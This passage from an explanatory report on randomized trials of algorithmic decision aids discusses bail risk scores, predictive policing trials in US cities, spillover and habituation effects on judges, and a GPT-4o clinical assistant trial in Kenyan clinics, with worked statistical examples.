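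A deeper limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method is based only on what people would do after a signature bond. It counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after paying bail. More than a quarter of arrestees in the trial had a new offense, but bail could apparently influence only one in 20, so most of the cash bail decisions counted as correct would not have prevented an offense.

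### Why the score alone gets only a range

Staff calculated a recommendation for every case, so researchers can ask what would have happened if the commissioner had always followed it, even though the score alone did not set bail for any group in the trial.

In 659 of the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner's decision matched the score's recommendation, so both were right or both were wrong, and these cases don't affect the comparison. In 195, the score recommended bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. The records show how these people behaved, so researchers know which was right. In the remaining 89, the commissioner set bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved after a signature bond. The commissioner was wrong about those who would have behaved well and the score was wrong about those who would have offended, so either could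 have made anywhere from 0 to 89 mistakes in this group.

Those 89 cases are 9.4% of the total, so they could shift the difference in error rates by up to 9.4 points in either direction. The method gives bounds, the lowest and highest differences that fit the data, rather than a single estimate. The group with the printout helps narrow the bounds, because the commissioner left fewer such cases in it and random assignment makes its members comparable to those in the other group.

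Bounds can still be enough to answer a question. Following the score would have meant bail for 195 people who got signature bonds and signature bonds for 89 who got bail. If more than 89 of the 195, or 46%, had no new offense, the score would have led to more needless bail than the commissioner's decisions did, whatever the other 89 would have done on signature bonds. Among everyone in that group with a signature bond, 70% had no new offense. Ben-Michael and colleagues find significantly more of these false positives for the score alone, especially among non-white arrestees.

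How much that counts against the score depends on ℓ. For violent crime, the commissioner alone does better if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offense by someone with a signature bond. For missed hearings, the threshold is 1.63. Below those values, it is unclear from the data which is better. The score alone did not do better than the commissioner alone at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100.

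Researchers can apply the same calculation to a system that did not exist during the trial by running the old cases through it. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the inputs of the score to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it whether to impose bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner and would have produced far more false positives. Current models are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about them, but a regulator could easily repeat the test with any new model and reject a bad one before a judge saw its advice. A new trial would be needed to learn how judges would respond to a good one.

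### The same score in Utah

The lab also set up trials of the score elsewhere, including one in Iowa that officials halted. The Utah trial covered four counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the trial randomized defendants rather than hearings, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first decision online from a file, without a hearing. Defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score, which removes one of the doubts about Dane County.

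The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they were not shown a score and 24% when they were. The score's recommendations differed much less between the two places than the decisions judges made without it.

| Share of cases | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Score advised against release without bail (control group) | 36% | 34% |
| Judges set cash bail without the score | 25% | 82% |
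| Judges set cash bail with the score | 26% | 76% |

Dane County's commissioner was more lenient than the score's advice, and Utah's judges were far harsher. Similar advice therefore reduced the use of bail in Utah but left it unchanged in Dane County. The effect of a decision aid depends on how far its advice is from current practice and how far people move toward it. Carlo Esqueda, who chaired the Dane County Community Justice Council, argued for local testing on similar grounds in its *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). He warned that a practice not tested locally may have unexpected results.

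New arrests are one test of whether Utah's judges made better decisions or only milder ones. The figures that Imai and colleagues give for each type of decision, when combined, show that about 17% of defendants in the group with the score were arrested again within two years, compared with 16% in the other group. The rough interval for this difference runs from 0.6 percentage points lower with the score to 2.3 points higher.

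The 2026 analysis divides defendants into four types. Police would not rearrest a "safe" defendant whatever the judge decided, and would rearrest a "hopeless" one either way. They would rearrest a "preventable" defendant only after release without bail, and a "backlash" defendant only after cash bail. This fixes the flaw in the earlier method, which had to count bail for a hopeless defendant the same as bail for a preventable one. But nobody can know which type a defendant is, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

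The researchers can still estimate the average value of the judges' decisions if they make two more assumptions. The first is that the value of each decision is a sum, with one part for what happened and separate parts for what would have happened otherwise. The second is that, after adjusting for everything in the file, nothing else about a defendant influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behavior. This second assumption is more plausible in Utah than in a courtroom because the researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officers' written accounts, which they analyzed with a language model. It is still weaker support than random assignment, because judges could also search online records, and the adjustment works only if the model captures whatever in an officer's account swayed the judge.

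On these assumptions, the answer depends on how bad one considers cash bail, a new crime, and needlessly jailing someone. The more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail, the better the score looks, because judges who saw it set less bail. For some combinations of weights, the data favor neither system. A gate should therefore fix the weights in advance, along with the rest of the analysis.

### Setting the pass mark before the first case

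In *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah State Courts announced in advance that they would check whether the score reduces missed hearings, new crime, new violent crime and days in jail before trial, or reduces some of these without increasing the others. Publishing this test was good practice, but it would be too lenient as a condition for deployment. If the four outcomes were independent, a score with no effect would have about a 10% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement in at least one. The requirement that the other outcomes not increase is also easier to meet in a small trial, because researchers are less likely to detect an increase when there are fewer cases.

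A gate should specify one primary outcome and the largest acceptable increase in each of the others. The system passes only if the confidence intervals exclude larger increases. In Dane County, the final report found no harm, but the score would not have passed if the limit for new crime had been two percentage points, because the rough interval reaches 3.5.

Fixing the outcome in advance also protects against chance findings in subgroups. In the first year's data, Imai and colleagues saw hints that the score made decisions milder for women and harsher for men with high scores, and they rightly called the evidence suggestive. An analyst who checks three outcomes for all arrestees, and then separately for women, men, white arrestees and non-white arrestees, makes 15 comparisons. If the tool has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one will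 look significant.

A regulator should accept a change in decisions as a benefit only where the decision itself does the harm or the good. Changed decisions are tempting as a primary outcome because researchers can measure them on the day of the hearing instead of waiting two years. In Dane County the changes were also statistically significant, and a vendor could have used them, along with Hanson's praise, to make a persuasive case for a product that had no detectable benefit. Utah's drop in cash bail may well be a benefit in itself, but a trial should count days in jail, since one person may pay a small bail within the hour while another stays locked up on a different charge.

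Dane County began using the score in April 2017, a month before the trial officially started. By the time the results came out in January 2024, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah were using it statewide. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* gives a candid account of the findings and describes the work as contributing to ongoing discussions about pretrial practice. A rule making deployment conditional on a trial would have required the county to decide in 2017 what it would do if the score made no measurable difference.

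## Choosing what to randomize when effects spill over: trials of crime forecasting

In the bail trials, researchers assumed that showing a judge the score for one defendant did not change what happened to any other defendant. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. It fails when there is a spillover, meaning that one unit's assignment affects another unit's outcome. A unit is whatever researchers randomly assign, such as a defendant, a judge, a police district or a day.

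Crime forecasting software identifies places where crime is likely, and police patrol them. A burglar who sees the patrol car may walk to the next street. If that street is in the control group, its crime rate no longer shows what would have happened without the software.

### When crime moves next door

Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries a month, and police start using a forecast in one of them. Burglaries there fall by ten, to 90, but five of those ten have moved to the control area, where the count rises to 105. The difference between the areas is now 15, but the total fell by only 5, from 200 to 195. Treating the difference as the number of burglaries prevented would overstate the forecast's effect threefold.

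Criminologists call this displacement. The opposite can also happen, because a burglar who doesn't know exactly where the patrols are may avoid the whole neighborhood. If burglaries fall to 90 in the treated area and 95 in the control area, the trial shows a gap of only 5 although the total fell by 15.

The totals give the right answer here only because the example assumes that burglary would otherwise have stayed at 100. In a real trial it might have risen or fallen anyway, so researchers need a comparison area that the patrols can't affect. To get one, they can leave a buffer zone, a ring of streets around the treated area, out of the control group and count its crime separately. If burglaries fall from 100 to 90 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 105 in the ring and stay at 100 farther away, the researchers can see that the treated area had 10 fewer burglaries and that half of those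 moved to the ring. But the ring leaves less territory for the comparison, and it misses crime that moves across town or to another time of day.

A two-level design measures spillover more directly. Researchers first randomize what share of people in each place get the treatment, and then which people get it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test job-placement help for young, educated jobseekers in France. A jobseeker who gets help may take a job that someone else would have got. For each of 235 local labor markets, the researchers randomly chose whether to assign 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of jobseekers to the program, then randomly picked the individuals.

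A hypothetical example shows why the towns with no program matter. Suppose 30% of jobseekers in those towns find stable work. In towns where half the jobseekers get help, 34% of those with help find work and 28% of those without it do. A trial run only in the second set of towns would show a gain of six percentage points. Compared with the towns with no program, the employment rate is four points higher for people with help and two points lower for people without it, so the overall gain is only one point.

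The real program did have such an effect. In the working-paper version, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) report that after eight months the jobseekers assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job. The gains did not last and came partly at the expense of jobseekers outside the program, especially in weak labor markets. The program seems to have had very little net benefit.

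An AI system that directs a scarce resource could produce the same illusion. If a sepsis alert brings a nurse to one patient sooner, a patient in the control group may wait longer. The trial would then count the harm to the second patient as part of the alert's benefit.

### What chance can assign

Researchers can avoid many spillovers by randomizing larger units, so that the people or places that affect one another land in the same group.

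| Chance assigns | Main advantage | Spillover that can remain | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Many units, so the groups are alike | One judge handles both groups and carries habits from one to the other | Staff must work in two ways at once |
| Decision-makers | Each person works in one way throughout | Colleagues talk and share resources | Fewer units, and judges differ |
| Sites | Colleagues share an assignment | Crime and patients cross boundaries | Very few units, which may differ greatly |
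| Time periods | The same staff and places appear in both groups | Effects last into the next period | Repeated switching, and staff can't unlearn what the tool taught them |

Randomizing larger units usually requires a larger trial, because cases from the same judge or district resemble one another. With only six districts, the three with the most crime could end up in the same group by chance. Researchers reduce that risk by sorting similar districts into blocks and randomizing within each block.

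The best unit to randomize is usually the smallest one that contains most of the spillover. To find it, researchers need some idea of how the spillover works.

### Spillover through the decision-maker

A judge can carry an effect from one case to another even if the defendants never meet. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine how responsive a judge is to a tool, meaning how likely the judge is to follow a recommendation that differs from the decision he or she would otherwise make. Earlier work mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu propose three models in which it depends on what the judge has seen so far:

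- **Exposure:** The judge responds more when the tool appears in a larger share of cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score only now and then may ignore it.
- **Capacity:** The judge responds less as high-risk warnings pile up, because nobody can act on an unlimited number of them.
- **Trust:** The judge responds less after seeing the tool make more mistakes. This model applies only where the judge learns how cases turned out.

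The exposure model can make a trial miss an effect completely. Suppose a judge disagrees with a tool in 30 of every 100 cases and follows it only when it has appeared in more than 60% of her cases so far. In a trial that shows her the tool in a random half of cases, the share settles near 50%, so she ignores the tool and the trial finds no response. After rollout, she sees the tool in every case and always follows it, which changes 30 of every 100 decisions. A regulator who took the trial as proof that the tool was harmless would have approved an untested change.

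A trial that randomized judges would avoid this, because some judges would see the tool in every case and others would never see it.

Responsiveness may also rise gradually as judges see the tool more often. Suppose it is *b* for a judge who has never seen the tool and *b* + *a* for one who always sees it. Let ρ be the amount by which the bail rate would rise if judges always followed the tool. A trial that shows the tool in half of all cases measures an effect of (*b* + *a*/2)ρ on decisions, but a full rollout produces (*b* + *a*)ρ, so the trial underestimates the effect of a full rollout by *a*ρ/2. If *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4 and ρ is 25 percentage points, the measured effect is 10 points and the effect of a full rollout is 15.

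Under the capacity model, the trial instead overstates the effect by *a*ργ/2, where γ (gamma) is the share of predictions that are high-risk. This is because responsiveness falls from *b* to *b* − *a*γ as the tool spreads from no cases to all of them. With *b* at 0.5, *a* at 0.4, ρ at 25 points and γ at 0.5, the trial again shows an effect of 10 points, but the rollout produces only 7.5. The same trial result can therefore precede a larger or smaller effect, and a regulator can't tell which without knowing how judges react to the tool.

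Under the trust model, the trial also overstates the effect, because a judge who sees the tool half as often sees half as many of its mistakes. But if judges' trust depends on the share of recommendations that were wrong, rather than the number, how often they see the tool makes no difference.

The evidence that real judges behave in these ways is thin. Raji and Liu simulated such judges using data from the Dane County trial. Varying which simulated judges saw the tool, and how often, changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed the models by design, so this shows only how large the error could be. Imai and colleagues had tested the real data for effects of one case on later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu object that the test only reshuffled the order of cases. The judge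 still saw the score in about half of them, so the test could not have detected whether that share affected the judge's decisions.

### Measuring the effects of repeated use

In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi reported in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance they reviewed dealt with how people change as they keep using a tool. They recommend estimating four effects, each comparing people with different histories of use.

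Suppose that a hospital has been testing an alert for six months, and that nurses miss the following shares of urgent cases on a given day:

| Nurse's history with the alert | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 10% |
| Has it today for the first time | 7% |
| Has had it throughout | 9% |
| Had it until yesterday but not today | 12% |

The global effect compares always having the alert with never having it. Here, always having it lowers the share of missed cases by one percentage point. The immediate effect compares first-time users with nurses who never had the alert, and first-time users miss three points fewer. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, and long-term users miss two points more. The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. The skilling effect compares nurses who have just lost the alert with those who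 never had it. Those who just lost it miss two points more, which suggests that nurses have come to depend on the alert.

If a trial measured only the global effect, this alert would look weak. The other figures show that it works well at first and then loses most of its benefit, perhaps because nurses tire of it. The hospital might therefore do better to reduce false alarms than to scrap the alert.

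To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. It randomly assigns some decision-makers to have the tool throughout, some to never have it, some to start using it on staggered dates, and some to stop on staggered dates. In an ordinary stepped-wedge rollout, by contrast, every site eventually gets the system. Spreading people over more groups makes the estimates less precise. A simpler trial, in which half of the decision-makers have the tool throughout, can measure the global effect with fewer people. The proposed design also assumes that decision-makers don't influence one another and that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. The second assumption is unrealistic for software updated monthly.

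The decision to deploy a tool depends mainly on its global effect, so a good default is to randomize decision-makers for long enough that habits can form. If an outage could be dangerous, it's worth adding groups that lose the tool. A court with a single commissioner can't randomize decision-makers. It could alternate long periods with and without the tool, although what the commissioner learned in one period would carry over into the next.

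### Shreveport randomized districts

The first published randomized trial of predictive policing took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (RAND, 2014) describes the trial, which was meant to compare two ways of choosing where to patrol. Each month, the police department's own statistical model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-by-400-foot square of a grid. Three districts received maps of the squares where that chance was at least 40%, and officers on overtime patrolled those squares. Three control districts also ran overtime operations, but they chose places where property crimes had recently clustered.

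Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the forecast group and 24 in the control group, compared with the same seven months of 2011. The difference of 16 was not statistically significant. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, cite RAND's estimate that the trial could detect only a fall in crime of at least 30%, so it could have missed a smaller but useful effect.

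The choice of districts left several ways for effects to spill over. All six districts bordered one another, so offenders could easily have moved between groups. Forecast districts borrowed officers from elsewhere when they ran short, and commanders from both groups may have exchanged information at department meetings. RAND thought any exposure of the control districts to the new methods would have been limited.

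Uneven patrols were a bigger problem. Officers in the two forecast districts under one command put in 4,062 hours in total, while those in the third put in 1,172 and followed a different strategy. By the end of the trial, monthly hours had fallen by more than 60%. During the first four months, when effort was highest, property crime in the two busier districts fell 35% relative to their controls. RAND rightly treats this finding as exploratory, because the researchers chose the period after seeing how the officers' hours had changed.

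Officers may also have learned little from the forecasts. The predicted squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's observers heard officers who were looking at a new map say they already knew where the hot spots were.

### Los Angeles randomized days

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a Los Angeles trial that randomized days. It ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 and covered 510 division-days. For each shift, an algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes, 150 meters on a side, where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's maps or the analyst's, chosen at random. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two.

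The algorithm used the mathematics of earthquake aftershock models. It gave each box a constant background risk, estimated from the previous year's crimes, and after each new crime added a risk that faded exponentially.

This design has two advantages over Shreveport's. The same officers worked the same streets on both kinds of day, so differences between districts could not distort the result. The researchers also counted crime across each whole division, including any burglary displaced from a box to a nearby street.

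The algorithm clearly forecast crime better than the analysts did. On days when officers used its map, 4.2% of crimes occurred inside its boxes, compared with 2.2% inside the analysts' boxes on days when officers used theirs. In Southwest division, the researchers could also score each map on days when officers were using the other one, so that patrols didn't suppress the crimes it had predicted. By this measure, 4.7% of crimes occurred inside the algorithm's boxes and 2.1% inside the analyst's.

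The study's best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, rests on weaker evidence. It comes from a regression, a statistical model relating the number of crimes each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week at average patrol levels. But the trial did not randomize patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, so they would have had less time to patrol on days with many crimes. More crime would therefore be associated with less patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing.

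That problem affects both kinds of day, so comparing them is more informative. On analyst days, an extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about half a crime fewer. The reduction per 1,000 minutes was therefore larger with the algorithm's map by about half a crime, with a rough 95% interval from 1.8 fewer crimes with the algorithm to 0.8 more. That interval includes zero, so the data don't show that patrol time was better spent in the algorithm's boxes.

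An intention-to-treat comparison, which needs no data on patrol time, supports the same conclusion. In Southwest, with 117 days of each kind, police recorded 981 crimes on algorithm days and 986 on analyst days. Across the three divisions, after allowing for the different numbers of days, the counts imply about 1% less crime on algorithm days, with a rough interval from 7% less to 5% more. A forecast with twice the accuracy therefore made no detectable difference to crime. Officers patrolled on both kinds of day, so the patrols themselves may still have reduced crime.

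If the effects of patrols lasted overnight, the trial could have understated the algorithm's benefit. Suppose using the algorithm's map prevents four crimes that day and two more the next day. About half of the days under either map follow an algorithm day, so both kinds of day gain an average of one prevented crime from the day before. The measured difference would be four crimes a day, although permanent use would prevent six. Mohler and colleagues assumed that days were independent and cited evidence that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours. They suggest that future trials leave buffer days between conditions or randomize whole weeks. In this example, randomizing by week would raise the measured difference to 5.7, but a trial of the same length would have only a seventh as many units to randomize.

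The researchers also ran a silent trial in two police divisions in Kent, England. They compared the algorithm's forecasts with an analyst's on the same 58 days, without randomizing anything or sending patrols. The algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone, compared with 6.8% for the analyst's, and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 4.0%. These are good results for boxes covering about a thousandth of the land, but they don't show whether patrols would have reduced crime.

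Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold forecasts to police, and three others served on its board of advisors. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, though the authors disclosed them and published enough data for readers to check the weak points.

### Philadelphia randomized patrol tactics

By 2015, software could forecast crime better than chance, but nobody knew what officers should do in the places it picked. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested three answers. They sorted 20 police districts into blocks of four with similar crime and demographics, and chance gave each district in a block a different condition:

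- In control districts, police worked as usual and could not log in to the software.
- In awareness districts, officers learned of the forecast areas at roll call and paid attention to them when they had time.
- In marked-car districts, a dedicated police car with uniformed officers also patrolled the areas.
- In unmarked-car districts, the dedicated car was unmarked, and its officers often wore plain clothes.

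Each day a program called HunchLab picked three squares, each 500 feet on a side, in every district. The first phase, from June to August 2015, covered property crime during the day shift. A second phase that winter covered violent crime in the evening.

The researchers had planned to count crimes only inside the squares, but ride-alongs showed that this made no sense because a square was barely larger than a city block and one-way streets forced officers to drive around it. The researchers therefore added all the neighboring squares to the treated area. This also limited displacement, since a theft still counted if the thief moved around the corner to commit it.

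Expected property crime was 31% lower with marked cars than in the control districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. Neither of the other tactics reduced the expected number of property crimes. In the eight hours after the marked cars left, property crime in the same areas was about 40% less likely, whereas displacement to a later time would have made it more likely. This decrease was not statistically significant either. The violent crime phase had too few crimes to be informative.

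The trial had low statistical power because crime is rare in a few city blocks during one shift. Police recorded only 68 property crimes in the forecast areas of all five control districts during the first phase. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated that even if marked cars cut the share of days with a property crime in the squares by 60%, the trial had only about a 14% chance of detecting the reduction.

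The title of their paper refers to Pope Francis, whose visit to the city was one reason for the break between the phases. They asked whether a longer trial without that interruption would have helped, and tried other changes too:

| Design | Chance of detecting a 60% reduction |
|---|---|
| Actual trial: 5 marked-car and 5 control districts, 90 days | 14% |
| Twice as long | 14% |
| 15 marked-car and 5 control districts | 24% |
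| 23 marked-car and 23 control districts | 32% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% |

Only the larger patrol areas gave an acceptable chance of success. But that calculation assumes marked cars would still cut crime by 60% across 15 times as much ground, which would surely take more cars. Patrolling the larger areas would also bring many more residents under police scrutiny, as Taylor and Ratcliffe point out.

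### Separating the forecast from the patrol

A police department that buys forecasting software and sends extra cars to the places the software picks makes two changes at once. If crime falls, the extra cars alone may be the cause. In the second Minneapolis experiment, extra patrols at known trouble spots reduced crime calls without any forecasting software.

To separate the two, researchers can randomize both the map and the patrol. Suppose such a trial produced these monthly crime counts in four groups of similar districts:

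| | Ordinary patrol | Extra patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Map of past crimes | 100 | 90 |
| Software forecast | 99 | 88 |

The software and the extra patrol together prevent 12 crimes. The extra patrol with the old map prevents 10, so the software adds only two. A buyer would need all four cells to see how little of the 12% drop came from the software.

None of the police trials covered every cell of the table. The Philadelphia researchers varied the patrol but used the same software in every treated district, and they stressed that evaluating the software was not their main goal. The awareness districts came closest to testing the forecast on its own, because they got the maps but no dedicated car. Expected property crime there was 11% higher than in the control districts, but the interval runs from 57% lower to almost three times the control level.

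The Los Angeles trial is the best test of the forecast itself because researchers held the style of patrol constant and varied only the map. The Shreveport trial was designed to make the same comparison, but commanders patrolled in different ways, which prevented it.

| Trial | What chance assigned | What the control group got | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, 2012 | 6 districts | Overtime patrols guided by recent crimes | No significant reduction |
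| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | 510 division-days | Patrols guided by an analyst's map | Better forecasts, but no clear difference in crime |
| Kent, 2013 | Nothing | No patrols, only an analyst's forecast to compare | Better forecasts |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 20 districts | Usual policing without the software | 31% less property crime with marked cars, not significant |

Forecasting software should have to pass the Los Angeles comparison before it is deployed, with equal patrol hours under both maps and total crime in a wide area as the primary outcome. If the software doesn't reduce crime more than a map of last year's crimes does under those conditions, the department should keep using the map of last year's crimes and spend the software money on patrols.

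### Predictive policing in 2026

Stand-alone crime forecasting products have largely fallen out of favor in the United States. According to an overview by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020 after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol started, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol later became Geolitica. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, has since taken over its clients and sells prediction as part of a wider package.

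The evidence has not grown much. R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that were randomized, took place in the field and accounted for displacement. R Street is more positive about risk terrain modeling, which forecasts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Evaluations in several cities found less crime where police acted on these forecasts. But officials also tailored their response to each location, so the evaluations don't show how much the forecasts contributed.

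Patrols can also affect later forecasts by changing the police records used to make them. The R Street Institute describes a simulation in which a PredPol-style algorithm, fed with drug arrests from Oakland, California, would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighborhoods where police had already made many arrests. More patrols there would lead to more arrests and then to more patrols. As with bail scores that predict re-arrest, a trial that measured crime by arrests would repeat the forecast's error, so researchers should count offenses that victims report, such as burglary.

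Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime by profiling that person, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. In Britain, RUSI's *Police.AI* describes predictive analytics as a rapidly expanding use of AI that several police forces have already adopted. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* reports that police and other criminal justice agencies there use at least 27 AI tools and have tried out another 27. Crime prediction is among the uses that the underlying study mapped.

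The British government has created a national center, Police.AI, to test products and offer those that meet its standards to every force, according to *New 115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*. Central testing could spare each force from running its own underpowered trial. But *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* says that in one early project, up to ten forces will pilot tools for handling digital evidence during 2026–27, and all forces will get them in 2027. That leaves little time to change course if the pilots go badly. Under a deployment gate, the national rollout would depend on the pilot results.

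The UK government has more time to test its planned crime map of England and Wales, which is supposed to detect, track and predict theft, knife crime and other offenses. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that the map has £4 million in funding, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a full rollout by 2030. Before the full rollout, the government could randomly assign police districts across many forces to plan patrols from either the new map or their analysts' existing ones. With the same patrol hours in both groups and buffer zones between neighboring districts, that trial could answer the question that Shreveport's was too small to answer.

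## Setting the size and length of a trial: an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The Shreveport and Philadelphia police trials were too small to detect a modest drop in crime. A trial of an AI assistant in Kenya enrolled nearly 10,000 patients but was also too small to detect a modest effect, because only about one patient in 50 had a bad outcome. The size a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is, how large an effect the researchers want to detect, and how many separate clinicians, courts or districts take part.

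### The trial at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most patients. As they fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends their notes, without names, to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A green light means the model found no problem, yellow offers advice, and red warns of a serious concern. Clinicians can ignore the advice and warnings.

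*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. The trial randomized clinicians rather than patients to limit spillover, and it enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, had already set out this schedule in a summary, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025).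 Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, decided which events counted.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |

The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they checked, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

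The panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28%. Getting clinicians to act on good advice would probably help patients more than improving the advice.

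A software error temporarily gave some control clinicians access to the tool. The researchers logged 45 protocol violations, about 1% of the control group, which is too few to hide much of an effect. Earlier use of the tool is a bigger concern. Penda had given it to half of its clinicians from January 30 to April 18, 2025, and the trial began four days later. Unless the trial happened to assign clinicians to the same groups as before, many in the control group had just spent up to eleven weeks learning from the alerts. If they kept some of those habits, the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians already partly trained by using it.

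### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for slightly more patients with AI than without it, giving an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favors the AI. It means that the odds of treatment failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with AI after adjustment.

Both figures can be correct, because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, as they were across cities in the pooled arrest trials. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this works:

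| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with AI because most of the AI patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

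The actual imbalance was large. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The statistical model allows each clinic and clinician to have a different underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic and keeps a few busy clinicians with unusual results from dominating the total. The estimates favored AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic were estimated separately.

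The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They could have relied less on the statistical model by randomizing clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in its earlier rollout.

Press reports of the trial's results can be confusing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* says that a 23% decrease in treatment failures was not statistically significant because failures were so rare. A listener would assume that fewer patients in the AI group had failed treatment, but more had. Rarity is also not the only possible explanation, because a tool with no effect could easily produce the same result. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved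 clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, so readers cannot tell that the adjusted estimate favors the AI. A fair report would give the counts, the adjusted estimate and its interval.

### How many patients a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When they compare two proportions, the number of patients they need in each group is approximately

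n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the failure rate without the tool and p₁ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

The Penda team planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 patients per group

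A 23% reduction, the size of the adjusted estimate, would lower the rate from 2.0% to 1.54%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.01516) / 0.0046² ≈ 12,900 patients per group

That is already more than two and a half times the number in the trial, before any allowance for clustering.

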